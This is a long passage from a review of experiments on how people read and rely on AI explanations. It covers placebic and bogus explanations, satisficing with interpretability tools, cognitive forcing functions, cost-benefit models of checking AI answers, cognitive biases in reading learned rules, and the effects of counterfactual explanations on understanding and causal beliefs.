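If people respond merely to being given a reason, an empty one should work about as well as a real one. Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested this in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. In a laboratory, 30 people got food recommendations from a program, with no explanation, a real one or an empty one. Eiband and colleagues report that empty explanations may lead to about as much trust as real ones.

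The cautious "may" is justified because thirty people in three groups is about ten per group, too few to detect most differences between real and empty explanations. The result also concerns ratings of trust rather than behaviour.

Later work on behaviour points the other way. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Some saw only the AI's prediction, while others also saw a "bogus" explanation, designed to be plausible but not faithful to the model. Fewer people in the second group followed the AI, and participants tended to stick with their own intuitions. The mere presence of a reason should not have this effect, but it would make sense if people read the explanation, compared it with their beliefs about winning songs and found it unconvincing.

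Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found a similar penalty with image classification in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*. People who saw explanations that made little sense to a human judged the system to be less accurate than it was, regardless of the accuracy they had observed while using it. They may have used the shortcut "if the reason looks like one I would give, the answer is probably right". If so, they would be projecting their own beliefs onto the AI, as described earlier, and would underrate a model that is accurate for unfamiliar reasons.

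It is reasonable to trust a model less when its explanation shows that it relied on irrelevant features. A model that identifies a dog by looking at the grass may well fail on the next dog, and designers hope explanations will help people notice such problems. But Nourani and colleagues found that participants mistakenly kept relying on their impression of the explanations even when they had direct evidence of how often the system was right.

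### Machine-learning practitioners, with and without tools

People who build models for a living have both the training and the motive to study an explanation, whereas online workers may have little reason to. *Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) reports a pre-registered experiment on 119 of these practitioners, who had over three years of machine-learning practice on average. Each received a $25 gift card regardless of performance.

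The participants examined a model that predicts from 1994 census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Kaur and colleagues assigned them to five conditions:

- Control: a coding notebook with a model and no built-in explanations. Participants had to find or write code for anything they wanted to see.
- GAM: static charts from a generalised additive model, which people can read directly because it adds up a separate contribution from each input.
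- SHAP: static charts of a black-box model.
- Explanation Dashboard: an interactive Microsoft tool built on the GAM.
- What-If Tool: an interactive Google tool built on the black box and SHAP.

All participants answered the same five multiple-choice questions about the data and the model, with an optional hint for each. One question gave a person's details and asked what the model had predicted and why. In the four tool conditions, it came with an attribution chart from which the researchers had removed the prediction. The correct answer was that the model predicted a high income because the positive contributions outweighed the negative ones. The second option gave the same prediction for a reason that was also right but easier to reach. The third attributed a low income to the large negative influence of the intercept, the model's starting value, which would tempt someone who looks only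 at the largest bar. The fourth attributed a low income to the person never having married, which sounds like common sense, and the fifth was wrong.

The table shows the results. The breakdown of wrong answers was calculated from the published counts. Participants rated their own effort from 1 to 7.

| Condition | Minutes | Effort | Hints used | Right | Plausible but wrong | Plainly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
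| Control | 19.7 | 4.2 | 3.1 | 59% | 35% | 6% |
| GAM | 3.9 | 3.3 | 1.4 | 44% | 46% | 10% |
| SHAP | 4.6 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 42% | 38% | 19% |
| Explanation Dashboard | 3.3 | 4.5 | 3.2 | 41% | 45% | 15% |
| What-If Tool | 4.6 | 4.7 | 3.5 | 42% | 42% | 17% |
| (Choosing at random) | | | | 40% | 40% | 20% |

People with tools took about a fifth as long as people without them, but answered roughly two in five questions correctly instead of three in five, a drop of about 17 percentage points. Kaur and colleagues had expected interactive features to make people think harder and do better. People who had these features reported more effort than those with static charts and used more than twice as many hints, but they were neither faster nor slower, and no more accurate. Several called the tools burdensome or stressful.

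Kaur and colleagues interpret all of this as satisficing. In their view, static charts seem so easy to understand that people accept the first plausible answer, while interactive tools are so tiring that people give quick answers to get the task over with, a pattern they call "surviving".

### Was it satisficing?

The last row of the table is a problem for this interpretation. Two of the five options counted as right, so random guessing would have scored 40% on average, and professionals with tools scored between 41% and 44%. Three of the five options were plausible, so random guessing would also have picked plausible answers 60% of the time, the same rate as the four tool groups combined.

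The comparison with the control group also gives only limited support for satisficing. Tools that encourage satisficing should lead people from right answers to plausible wrong ones, but that shift accounts for only about 7 of the 17 points. The other 10 or so came from the plainly wrong option, which had been written to be neither right nor tempting. Some participants seem to have settled for less than a good-enough answer, or to have misunderstood the charts altogether.

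Kaur and colleagues report that participants who chose plausible wrong answers mostly chose the one suggested by the chart's look, whereas random choices would have been split evenly between that answer and the common-sense one. Participants who had spent more hours with such tools chose the answer suggested by the chart's look somewhat less often, although experience explained only a small part of the variation. This is decent evidence that some people read the most prominent feature of a chart and stopped. Because the analysis combined all five questions, it can't show how many went by the largest bar.

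Others may hardly have used the chart. One participant with the What-If Tool relied on common sense about income, age and occupation, and wrote, "Even without looking at feature importance, I could make guesses of the prediction". Ignoring the explanation is also a shortcut, but a different one from reading only part of it.

The control condition also differed from the others in more than the absence of explanations. Its participants read documentation and wrote code far more often, which probably taught them things about the data that a finished chart would not. That work took time, so they didn't spend all of the 15 extra minutes deliberating over answers. They also had access to some explanations, because the notebook included code for ranking the inputs, and for the question described above, anyone who clicked on the hint saw the attribution chart. The experiment is therefore better described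 as comparing explanations people had to work for with explanations they were given. That comparison is useful for training data scientists, but it doesn't show that removing charts, without giving people something to do instead, would help them understand a model better.

Hints are unlikely to explain the control group's advantage, since people with interactive tools used at least as many and gained nothing. Lower confidence is another possible explanation. Across all participants, those who were less confident in their answers did better, as did those who suspected errors in the data, where Kaur and colleagues had planted some. However, these correlations combine all five groups, and the control group was both less confident and more accurate. The correlations might exist only because writing code lowers people's confidence and also improves their accuracy.

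More generally, satisficing as Kaur and colleagues use the term would have been hard to rule out, because they count errors with low effort as satisficing through ease and errors with high effort as satisficing through frustration. Their framework also can't identify a particular shortcut. They write that people are always boundedly rational, and that the framework concerns whether people are boundedly rational rather than how.

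The study's data might allow a sharper test of whether participants were satisficing or misunderstanding the chart. The five options appeared in random order. A satisficer, who reads down the list and stops at the first acceptable answer, should choose plausible options more often when they are near the top, while someone who reads every option but misunderstands the chart should choose them equally often wherever they appear.

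### Making people think first

If people accept AI advice because they don't stop to think, a design that makes them stop should help. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such designs, which they call cognitive forcing functions. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI was right about the ingredient 75% of the time. In the ordinary version, its suggestion and explanation appeared immediately. One forcing version showed them only when participants clicked a button, another after participants gave their own answer, and the third after a 30-second wait.

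The analysis covered 199 people. When the AI was wrong about the ingredient, 64% of answers followed it in the ordinary version and 48% in the forcing versions. The share of correct answers rose from 8% to 27%. People who worked on the same questions without any AI got 49% right, so forcing people to think recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the wrong advice. For the full decision, which included the replacement, overreliance fell from 30% to 26%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

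Overall accuracy was nearly the same with forcing (57%) as without it (56%). Those totals imply that forcing lowered accuracy from roughly 72% to 67% when the AI was right. Forcing made people warier of the AI in general but only slightly better at recognizing when it was wrong.

The results also do not show whether people thought harder about the explanation. People who have to click for advice may not bother, and people who have already given an answer may anchor on it and be reluctant to change it. Either would lead them to follow fewer wrong suggestions without reading the explanation any better. Everyone who got advice could also get an explanation with it, so the experiment shows the effect of changing an explanation's timing but not the effect of adding one.

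Many participants seem not to have studied the explanations closely. The AI made errors because it failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and the explanation listed the ingredients the AI had recognised. A participant could have compared that list with the photograph and seen that, say, the rice was missing. In the ordinary version, most answers still followed the wrong suggestion.

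### When checking is cheap

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit of getting it right, and follow the AI when checking isn't worth it. They object to treating overreliance as a flaw built into human thinking. On their account, explanations often fail to reduce overreliance because checking them takes about as much effort as doing the task.

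In a simplified form, a person should check when

(1 − *q*) × *b* > *c*

where *q* is how likely she thinks the AI is to be right, *b* is what a correct answer is worth to her, and *c* is the extra effort of checking. (This assumes that checking always reveals and corrects an error.) Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time and a correct answer pays 50 cents. Checking is then worth 0.2 × 50 = 10 cents. If doing the task alone feels like 15 cents' worth of effort, she follows the AI. If an explanation reduces the effort to 4 cents, she checks. If a correct answer pays only 1 cent, checking is worth a fifth of a cent and she follows the AI even with the explanation.

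Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea in five studies with 731 online participants, who had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path from the start to that exit, and when the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall. Participants practised with feedback before the main task, so they could learn what the AI's errors looked like.

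On the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, people with highlighted paths followed the AI's errors less often than people who saw only its suggestion. The estimated difference was 1.74 on the statistical model's scale (95% interval 0.89 to 2.76), and a later study found it again. The estimates were 0.92 on medium mazes and 0.16 on small ones, and both intervals included zero. The account predicts this order because highlights save the most effort on the hardest mazes.

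The study shows that a highlighted path helps on large mazes, but it doesn't establish that the path helps less on smaller ones. The interval for small mazes ran from −1.7 to 2.2, which includes the effect found on the large mazes, and the interval for medium mazes also included that effect.

In a second study, the explanation was harder to use because it gave the path as a written list of directions, such as "left, up, right". People followed more of the AI's errors with the written path than with the highlighted one, on both medium and large mazes. The written path was no better than having no explanation.

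A small exploratory study took the opposite approach and coloured the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall. None of the 15 participants who saw this followed a wrong suggestion. Vasconcelos and colleagues take this as a sign that overreliance can be reduced to zero. But a program that can colour the illegal part of a path has already detected the AI's error, and could withhold the suggestion. The result shows that people heed an obvious warning, which has little to do with explanations.

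In the fourth study, 114 people solved large mazes for a bonus of 1 cent per correct answer in one half and 50 cents in the other. As predicted, they followed fewer of the AI's errors when the bonus was higher. Shaw and Nave similarly found that payment and feedback together made people reject more of a chatbot's wrong answers, but the maze study gave no feedback, so feedback can't explain its result.

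The last study tried to measure how much effort an explanation saves. Participants first chose between 100 credits for a maze with only the AI's suggestion and 50 credits for one that also had an explanation. If they took the explanation, the next offer for it fell, and if they refused, it rose. After five choices, the offer had settled near the point where they valued the two options equally. They gave up about 17 more credits for highlights on medium mazes than on small ones, and about 19 more for highlights than for written directions. A hundred credits were worth at most 10 cents, so the sums were small, but both differences were in the direction expected if people value explanations for the effort they save.

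Participants in the first three studies earned a flat $4 whether or not they answered correctly. Many checked anyway, so *b* has to include pride, enjoyment or a sense of duty, and some participants did say they enjoyed the mazes. Including these motives is reasonable, but it makes the account harder to refute, because anyone who checks without a financial reason can be assumed to have one of them.

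Vasconcelos and colleagues also apply the account inconsistently to other people's experiments. They suggest at one point that forcing functions reduce overreliance by making the task harder, and at another that forcing functions reduce it by making the AI harder to rely on. Only the second suggestion fits their own results, because without explanations people followed more of the AI's errors when the mazes were harder.

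### Where the accounts part ways

Satisficing and weighing costs are close relatives, because a satisficer is also saving effort and may demand a better answer when more money is at stake. The real contrast is with the idea that an explanation works as a cue, so that people agree more readily because a reason is present or sounds right. These two ideas predict different behaviour when the AI is wrong:

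| What changes | If the explanation is a cue | If people weigh the cost of checking | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plausible explanation that is hard to check is added | More agreement | No change | More agreement on LSAT questions, no change in mazes |
| An explanation that is easy to check is added to a hard task | More agreement | Less agreement | Less agreement in mazes |
| Correct answers pay more | Little change | Less agreement | Less agreement in mazes |

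The first row is the hardest for Vasconcelos and colleagues to account for. They suggest that the LSAT arguments were too demanding to be useful, which would explain why the arguments didn't help, but not why they did harm. A person who finds an explanation too much trouble can ignore it and be no worse off than if she had never seen it. For agreement with wrong answers to go up, the explanation must have made the AI seem more reliable or the wrong answer seem better, and the simple rule above covers neither.

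The maze results are equally hard to explain with the cue account. A written list of directions is a kind of reason, but it did not make people follow the AI more. Perhaps "left, up, right" isn't persuasive because people can't tell from reading it whether the route is good, whereas an argument about an LSAT question can seem right on its own.

Mazes are also unusual because the highlighted path and the walls on the screen are all a person needs to check the AI's answer. A loan officer who sees that the interest rate added 12 points to an applicant's risk can't use that to check whether the applicant will default. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that methods such as SHAP don't necessarily let people judge whether a prediction is correct. If so, their account predicts that feature attributions will seldom reduce overreliance in lending, even when loan officers try hard to check the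 AI's predictions.

It also predicts that overreliance will get worse as AI improves. If a correct answer is worth 50 cents, checking is worth 10 cents when the AI is right 80% of the time, but only 1 cent when it is right 98% of the time. A reasonable person would then stop checking and miss most of the remaining errors. This would be the best use of her time, but a researcher who counted only the AI's errors would record that she overrelied on nearly all of them. Where one wrong answer can kill someone, *b* is large enough to justify checking even a very good AI, but the person checking isn't always the one who would be harmed.

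Kaur and colleagues' results seem to contradict the maze studies, since the people with the most convenient explanations did worse than those who had to write code. One way to reconcile the results is to separate the effort of reading an explanation from the effort of checking it. Highlighted words in a review take a second to read, but to check them a person has to read the whole review. Similarly, anyone can see the longest bar in a SHAP chart, but few people can tell whether it supports the conclusion they draw from it. A highlighted path through a maze is easy to both read and check. Explanations might do the most harm when they are easy to read and hard to check, because people get an answer quickly but have no practical way to find out if it is wrong.

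None of these experiments varied the two kinds of effort separately. A researcher could do so with the beer reviews by keeping the AI's highlights the same and changing the length of the surrounding text. If people weigh the effort of reading against its benefit and know what they are missing, they should follow more of the AI's errors on long reviews, and higher pay should get them to read the whole text. If they stop because the highlighted words already seem to answer the question, length and pay should both matter less. Recording which parts of the review they looked at would show whether they saw the contrary evidence and dismissed it or never reached it.

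## Known reasoning errors tested on rules and counterfactuals

Psychologists have documented many errors that people make when they judge evidence. Some researchers use these findings to predict, before running an experiment, how people will misread an AI explanation. The experiment can then test whether people use a particular shortcut, which is an advantage over only counting how often they follow wrong advice. However, people may reason differently about an AI explanation than they did about the puzzles in the original experiments.

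### Biases in reading if-then rules

In *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases*, Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz (2018) considered how each of twenty biases and related effects might distort the reading of an if-then rule that an algorithm has learned from data. They chose rules because researchers can convert many kinds of model into them. One of their examples is that if a mushroom has a white veil and a foul odour, it is poisonous, with 90% confidence and 5% support. Confidence is how often the rule is right when its conditions are met. Support is the share of all cases in the data that fit both its conditions and its conclusion. Among 1,000 mushrooms, this rule would be right about 50 and wrong about five or six.

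The conjunction fallacy is the most famous of these errors. Tversky and Kahneman described Linda, a bright, outspoken woman who had cared about social justice as a student, and asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the second, which can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. The usual explanation is that people judge probability by resemblance, and Linda resembles a feminist. Kliegr and colleagues suggest that people may likewise prefer rules that match their mental picture of a poisonous mushroom or a bad borrower, even when other rules predict better.

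Someone who finds a longer rule more convincing isn't necessarily committing a fallacy, because an extra condition can make a rule more accurate, whereas extra detail can only make a claim about Linda less likely. Suppose a lender's records contain 100 long loans, 30 of which ended in default. The rule "if the loan is long, the borrower will default" is right 30% of the time. Forty of the 100 loans also had a high interest rate, and 20 of those ended in default. Adding "and the rate is high" makes the rule apply to fewer loans, but it is then right 50% of the time.

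Misreading the word "and" is a clearer mistake. When psychologists asked people to shade the part of a diagram that "bank tellers and feminists" described, about a quarter shaded everyone in either group. If the lender also has 40 short loans with a high rate, a reader who makes this mistake will think the longer rule covers 140 loans instead of 40. Each added condition will then seem to widen the rule when it narrows it.

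Some of the biases on the list should have opposite effects. Information bias, the tendency to want more information even if it can't affect the decision, should make people prefer rules with extra conditions. The weak evidence effect, which Rastogi and colleagues included in their formula, should make people reject a rule that has an unimpressive condition added to it. Kliegr and colleagues don't say when each tendency is stronger, so their list is compatible with either result.

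### Do shorter rules seem more plausible?

Machine learning researchers usually assume that shorter rules are easier to interpret. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2018) questioned this with five experiments, in which a total of 390 online workers judged how plausible different rules were.

In the first experiment, participants saw pairs of rules and chose the more plausible one. In a pair about edible mushrooms, the longer rule required broad gills, a smooth stalk, one ring and a brown spore print, while the shorter one required only a smell of anise. The two rules in a pair mostly performed about equally well on the data, but participants weren't shown how well each rule performed. The table gives the correlation between a rule's length and its plausibility, from −1 to 1. Positive numbers mean that participants preferred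 longer rules. The last column comes from a second experiment, described below.

| Subject of the rules | Rule pairs | Judgements | Correlation | Correlation after a check on "and" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic accidents by country | 80 | 408 | 0.05 | |
| Quality of life in cities | 36 | 184 | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| Film ratings | 32 | 160 | −0.01 | |
| Mushrooms | 10 | 250 | 0.37 | 0.28 |

People did not prefer shorter rules for any of the four topics, and they significantly preferred longer ones for cities and mushrooms. The mushroom result is less certain than it looks because the 250 judgements covered only ten pairs of rules. Fürnkranz and colleagues treated each judgement as separate evidence, which gives strong evidence about those ten pairs but little about other mushroom rules.

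This seems to contradict Lombrozo's finding that people consider explanations with fewer causes more believable. But her participants had to suppose that the causes existed, for example that a patient had two diseases instead of one, whereas the conditions in a rule are observed facts, like symptoms. People may want few assumptions but plenty of evidence, just as a doctor is usually more confident after seeing four symptoms than after seeing one.

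For the second experiment, Fürnkranz and colleagues added questions that tested whether people understood "and" in the logical sense. Each question included a rule whose conditions could never be true together. Among people who passed, the preference for longer rules disappeared for cities but persisted for mushrooms, so misreading "and" may be part of the explanation. But the added questions also excluded more people. The failure rate on the entry quiz rose from 11% to 31% for cities and from 13% to 44% for mushrooms. Those who remained may have been more careful readers who would have judged the rules differently even without the questions.

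In another experiment, Fürnkranz and colleagues had people rate the relevance of individual properties and conditions, and compared these ratings with the plausibility of the rules. For mushrooms, plausibility went up with the relevance of a rule's most relevant property (a correlation of 0.27) but slightly down with the average relevance of its properties (−0.11). For cities, plausibility was related to both the relevance of the most relevant condition and the average, and for traffic neither measure had a clear effect. One convincing condition may therefore be enough to make people accept a whole rule. Similarly, some of the students studied by Rawshan and colleagues looked only at the largest bars of a chart.

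That shortcut could also lead readers to prefer longer rules even if they understand "and" correctly. If each condition has a 20% chance of striking a reader as highly relevant, a rule with four conditions has a 59% chance of containing at least one that does.

An earlier study by Paulheim suggests that people also care whether a rule's conditions belong together. Participants were inclined to accept that a city has a high quality of life if it is a European capital of culture and home to many book publishers, but they found the rule less plausible when it combined the capital of culture with the number of airlines founded in the city.

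These results concern which rules people believe. Participants judged claims about mushrooms and cities, and were not asked to work out what a model would predict or why. Fürnkranz and colleagues also note that none of their participants were experts and that no psychologist helped design the experiments.

### Three out of three or ninety out of a hundred

Kliegr and colleagues use insensitivity to sample size as their main example. People pay attention to how often a rule has been right but too little to the number of cases behind that figure. For example, a rule that was right in 3 of 3 cases looks better to an analyst than one that was right in 90 of 100, because its confidence is 100% rather than 90%.

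To compare them properly, she needs some idea of how accurate rules tend to be. The simplest assumption, called a uniform prior, is that every accuracy from 0% to 100% is equally likely before she sees any cases. If a rule has then been right in *k* of *n* cases, Bayes' rule gives

expected accuracy = (*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

This is 4/5, or 0.80, for the first rule and 91/102, or about 0.89, for the second. Three cases are too few to rule out a mediocre rule, so the analyst should choose the second. She shouldn't be certain, though, because there is about a 36% chance that the first rule is more accurate.

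The answer also depends on the prior. If the analyst's experience with similar rules is equivalent to seeing nine right answers in ten cases, she should add 9 to the number of right answers and 10 to the number of cases, instead of 1 and 2. The rule with three cases then has the higher expected accuracy, at 12/13, or 0.92, compared with 99/110, or 0.90. So preferring the small sample is an error only if she had no good reason to expect accurate rules.

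With learned rules, she usually has reason to expect the opposite, because an algorithm may search thousands of candidate rules and some will look perfect by luck. Of 1,000 useless rules that are each right half the time, about 125 would be right in 3 of 3 cases, but practically none in 90 of 100.

Fürnkranz and colleagues tested whether people neglect a rule's support (how many films it covers) by adding numbers to the film rules. When participants saw each rule's support and confidence (how often it was right), plausibility rose with confidence (a correlation of 0.24) but had no significant relation to support (−0.08). Without the numbers, neither had mattered.

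This result fits the predicted bias but doesn't show that the bias led people to choose worse rules. In one pair from the experiment, the first rule was right for 518 of 995 films and the second for 29 of 55. Under a uniform prior, their expected accuracies are 0.521 and 0.526. A participant who looked only at the percentages would have chosen the better rule, because with 55 films the prior barely changes the estimate. A pair like 3 of 3 against 90 of 100 would have been a much better test.

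Kliegr and colleagues recommend giving counts, such as "80 out of 100", instead of percentages as a remedy. The result also casts some doubt on this, because the film rules already came with both counts and percentages, and participants still made little use of support. Counts may have helped somewhat, but the experiment could not show this because it had no group that saw only percentages.

### Predictions carried over from psychology

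Kliegr and colleagues acknowledge that they had to rely mostly on their own experience of machine learning to connect the biases with rules. The table covers eleven of the twenty biases. Its last column shows whether Fürnkranz and colleagues tested each prediction on learned rules or whether it comes only from psychology.

| Bias or effect | What the original evidence was about | Predicted effect on reading rules | Status |
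|---|---|---|---|
| Insensitivity to sample size | Births in large and small hospitals | People overrate rules based on few cases | Tested, partly supported |
| Misreading "and" | The Linda problem | Longer rules seem to cover more cases | Tested, partly supported |
| Recognition heuristic | Which of two cities is larger | People prefer rules with familiar terms | Tested, no clear effect |
| Weak evidence effect | Forensic evidence of guilt | A weak condition makes a rule less plausible | Carried over |
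| Unit bias | How much food people eat | All conditions seem equally important | Carried over |
| Primacy effect | Product descriptions and prices | People favour the rule they see first | Carried over |
| Confusion of the inverse | Estimates of category membership | "If A then B" becomes "if B then A" | Carried over |
| Information bias | Choosing medical tests | People like irrelevant extra conditions | Carried over |
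| Negativity bias | Naming the colour of printed words | Rules with negative words seem more important | Carried over |
| Reiteration effect | Repeated general statements | Overlapping rules make each other more believable | Carried over |
| Confirmation bias | Testing hypotheses | People pick out rules that suit their own view | Carried over |

Fürnkranz and colleagues tested the recognition heuristic indirectly. They estimated how familiar each topic was to participants from how central it was in the network of links between Wikipedia articles. They found no significant relation between this measure and plausibility, but a well-connected article isn't necessarily about something a particular reader has heard of.

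One of the more convincing untested predictions is that confusion of the inverse is a danger with almost any statistical rule. Suppose that 50 of a lender's 1,000 borrowers default, 400 have long loans, and 40 are in both groups. Then 80% of borrowers who default have long loans, but only 10% of borrowers with long loans default. A loan officer who confuses the two percentages will think long loans are eight times as risky as they are.

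Unit bias is less likely to apply to explanations. In the original research, people ate more when they were given food in larger units. Nobody knows whether someone who treats a large pretzel as one portion will also treat a weak condition as one full reason. The student in the study by Rawshan and colleagues who judged by the number of bars of each colour may have done something similar, or may just have wanted to be quick.

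Kliegr and colleagues also suggest a remedy for nearly every bias, but warn that most have little support from applied research. Some of the remedies conflict. To reduce overconfidence, they suggest showing fewer rules and conditions, but they also suggest giving more information about each unfamiliar condition. In one study they cite, paying people for correct answers lowered the rate of the conjunction fallacy from 58% to 33%. In another, neither payment nor feedback helped unless the researchers first simplified the problem. Similarly, in the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, people made better use of explanations that were easy to check.

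### Counterfactual and causal explanations of the same decision

An AI system can explain why a driver is over the alcohol limit by giving a cause ("because he drank 5 units") or a counterfactual ("if he had drunk 3 units, he would have been under"). Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, predicted that the counterfactual would help people more. They based this on psychological evidence that counterfactuals make people think about both what happened and what could have happened. In an eye-tracking study they cite, people looked at one picture when they heard a causal statement but several when they heard a counterfactual.

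In one study, 127 volunteers tested a fictional app called SafeLimit, which judged whether someone was over the legal limit for driving. It used the number of units the person had drunk, how long they had been drinking, their weight and gender, and whether their stomach was full. During training, participants predicted the app's answer for one person at a time, then saw the correct answer with a counterfactual explanation, a causal one or a plain description such as "John was over the limit". Afterwards they predicted answers for new people without feedback or explanations, so they could no longer copy anything from the screen.

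People who had seen counterfactuals predicted the app's answers more accurately than people who had seen only descriptions. Contrary to the hypothesis, they were no more accurate than people who had seen causal explanations, but they were more satisfied with the explanations and trusted them more. Ratings were a poor guide to performance, as they had been in the experiments by Buçinca and colleagues with photographs of food.

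It is surprising that accuracy did not differ, because the counterfactual contains more information. If John was over the limit with 5 units but would have been under it with 3, the most he could have drunk while staying under it is between those amounts. The causal explanation implies only that some smaller amount would have kept him under the limit. Participants may not have used the extra information, or may not have needed it, since everyone also learned the correct answers during training.

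The preference for counterfactuals isn't necessarily a mistake either. Participants may have liked learning what John could have done differently, even if this didn't help them predict the app's answer for Mary. They would be mistaken if they took their satisfaction to mean that they understood the app better. Warren and colleagues note that people tend to overestimate how well they understand complicated mechanisms.

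Warren and colleagues also found that explanations worked better for inputs with a few distinct values, such as a full or empty stomach, than for continuous ones such as weight. They had predicted this from evidence that people who imagine how an accident could have turned out differently don't spontaneously change things like speed or time. A full or empty stomach may instead be easier to learn about because it has only two values. Either way, the finding matters for designers because most algorithms that search for counterfactuals treat both kinds of input alike. Warren and colleagues suggest that applicants may understand "change your credit score from bad to good" better than "raise it from 3.4 to 4.6", although the first is less precise.

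Byrne's *How people understand counterfactual explanations for decisions by AI systems* describes findings that counterfactuals can also influence whether people choose a safe or a risky option. That could be valuable when the AI advises against driving, but it is evidence about whether people follow an AI, not whether they understand it.

Psychologists have also found that people resist a valid conclusion when they think of another condition that might have to hold. A reader told that John was over the limit because he drank 5 units might refuse to conclude that a similar man who drank 5 units would be over it, because that man could have had a large dinner. This counts as an error in a logic puzzle, but here the reader would be right, since the app does take a full stomach into account. To get readers to draw the conclusion, a designer would have to mention stomach fullness in the explanation.

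SafeLimit is an unusual test because it uses a standard formula for estimating blood alcohol, so its answers roughly match what happens in people's bodies. A participant who already knows about alcohol can predict many of the answers without learning anything about the app. Someone who takes "if he had drunk 3 units" as a fact about drinking, instead of a fact about the app, makes no mistake here, though the same kind of reading could be a serious error with most AI models.

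### An office plant and a higher salary

Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, argue that counterfactual explanations encourage this misreading. People often use counterfactuals to talk about causes. For example, they will say that a painkiller with side effects made a runner lose the race if she could have taken one without side effects, but they blame it less if the alternative was just as bad. However, most AI models learn correlations, and most algorithms that generate counterfactuals ignore what causes what. A model might predict a high salary for anyone who rents a penthouse, because well-paid people rent penthouses. The model would then have predicted a higher salary for Tom if he had rented one, but renting one wouldn't raise his actual salary.

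In Tešić and Hahn's first experiment, 93 people had to advise a friend called Tom, who wanted to earn more. One group heard nothing about AI. A second group learned that an AI system had used nine facts about Tom to predict that he earned less than £30,000 a year. A third group also saw a counterfactual for each fact, such as that the system would have predicted a higher salary if Tom had owned an office plant. Tešić and Hahn made up the explanations and chose some facts that could plausibly raise a salary (an advanced degree), some that seemed irrelevant (an office plant or a smart watch) and some that were more likely to result from a higher salary (a penthouse or expensive clothes).

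Participants rated from 0 to 100 whether they would expect people with an office plant, for example, to earn more, and whether they would recommend that Tom get one in the hope of raising his salary. The first rating measures belief in a correlation, and the second belief in a cause. People who saw counterfactuals gave stronger recommendations than people who saw only the prediction, but their expectations were not significantly higher. This suggests that the explanations changed what people thought would raise Tom's salary, not just how well they thought the facts predicted it. Recommendations about the degree and about working in the public or private sector didn't differ significantly between the groups, probably because most people already believed these could affect pay.

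Other readings are possible. Tom had asked for advice, so participants may have thought the experimenters wanted them to pass on the counterfactuals as the answer. The explanations were also rather strange as a set, because each of nine changes was enough on its own to reverse the prediction. That would make sense if Tom were just below the threshold, where even a tiny effect could reverse it, but participants were not told that he was. Someone who read "an office plant would have changed the result" could easily have imagined a large effect.

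A causal reading is sometimes right. If a lender follows a model's predictions, an applicant who learns that a shorter loan would have changed the prediction can shorten the loan and get it approved, even if that makes her no more likely to repay. Tom's AI system doesn't make decisions, so he wouldn't benefit from changing its prediction.

In their second experiment, Tešić and Hahn recruited 271 people and gave half of them a note. The version for people who saw counterfactuals explained that AI systems learn correlations, that a factor correlated with a higher salary doesn't necessarily cause one, and that the explanations also described correlations. Counterfactuals again led to stronger recommendations than the prediction alone when people didn't get the note. Recommendations were significantly weaker among those who saw counterfactuals and got the note, and about as strong as in the groups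 that saw only the prediction.

The note appeared on its own page and again before the questions, so participants very likely saw it. It also made the expected answer almost explicit, so some may have lowered their ratings without changing their minds. A line of small print under a real explanation would probably have a smaller effect.

The note also applies the same warning to an advanced degree as to an office plant, and recommendations seem to have dropped for nearly all nine facts. A reader who takes it seriously may give up some true beliefs about causes along with the false ones. To prevent that, the note would have to list the factors that do raise salaries, and a model that has learned only correlations can't identify them.

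## What users say and do, in interviews and at work

Most experiments on AI explanations infer people's shortcuts from their answers. Some researchers have tried to observe how people read explanations by asking for their reasons, having them think aloud or tracking their eyes. Others have studied professionals, such as judges, who use AI systems or risk scores at work. Both approaches get closer to how people really read explanations, but people can report only the shortcuts they notice, and records of judges' decisions seldom show the reasons for them.

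### Faith in numbers

The robot that explained itself only in numbers, the case in *Explainability Pitfalls*, comes from a larger study. Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2021), in *The Who in XAI*, compared 96 students on an AI course at an American university with 83 Mechanical Turk workers who knew nothing about AI or programming. Participants imagined that they were stranded space explorers who depended on robots to fetch food across a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava. They watched videos of three robots, which ran the same algorithm and made exactly the same moves but gave different commentaries:

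- The first robot gave reasons in ordinary language, for example that it was waiting for a gap between the boulders.
- The second announced each action ("I will stand still") without a reason.
- The third displayed five numbers without labels.

Each number was the algorithm's estimate of how much future reward an action would bring, and the robot always took the action with the highest number. On one screen, action 4 had a value of about 2.07, action 0 had 1.33 and the others were negative. Someone who knew what the numbers meant could tell that the robot was about to take action 4 and that action 0 ranked second. They could not tell why action 4 was better, because the algorithm doesn't keep that information. The researchers didn't tell participants what the numbers meant.

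Participants ranked the robots on five dimensions and wrote a reason for each ranking. The students' top choice on all five was the robot that gave reasons. Friendliness was the only dimension on which the online workers clearly preferred it to the robot that announced its actions. The table shows which of the other two robots each group ranked higher.

| Dimension | Students | Online workers |
|---|---|---|
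| How understandable its explanations were | Announcements | Announcements |
| Confidence that it could do the task | No clear difference | Announcements |
| Intelligence | Numbers | No clear difference |
| Friendliness | Announcements | Announcements |
| Willingness to give it a second chance | No clear difference | Announcements |

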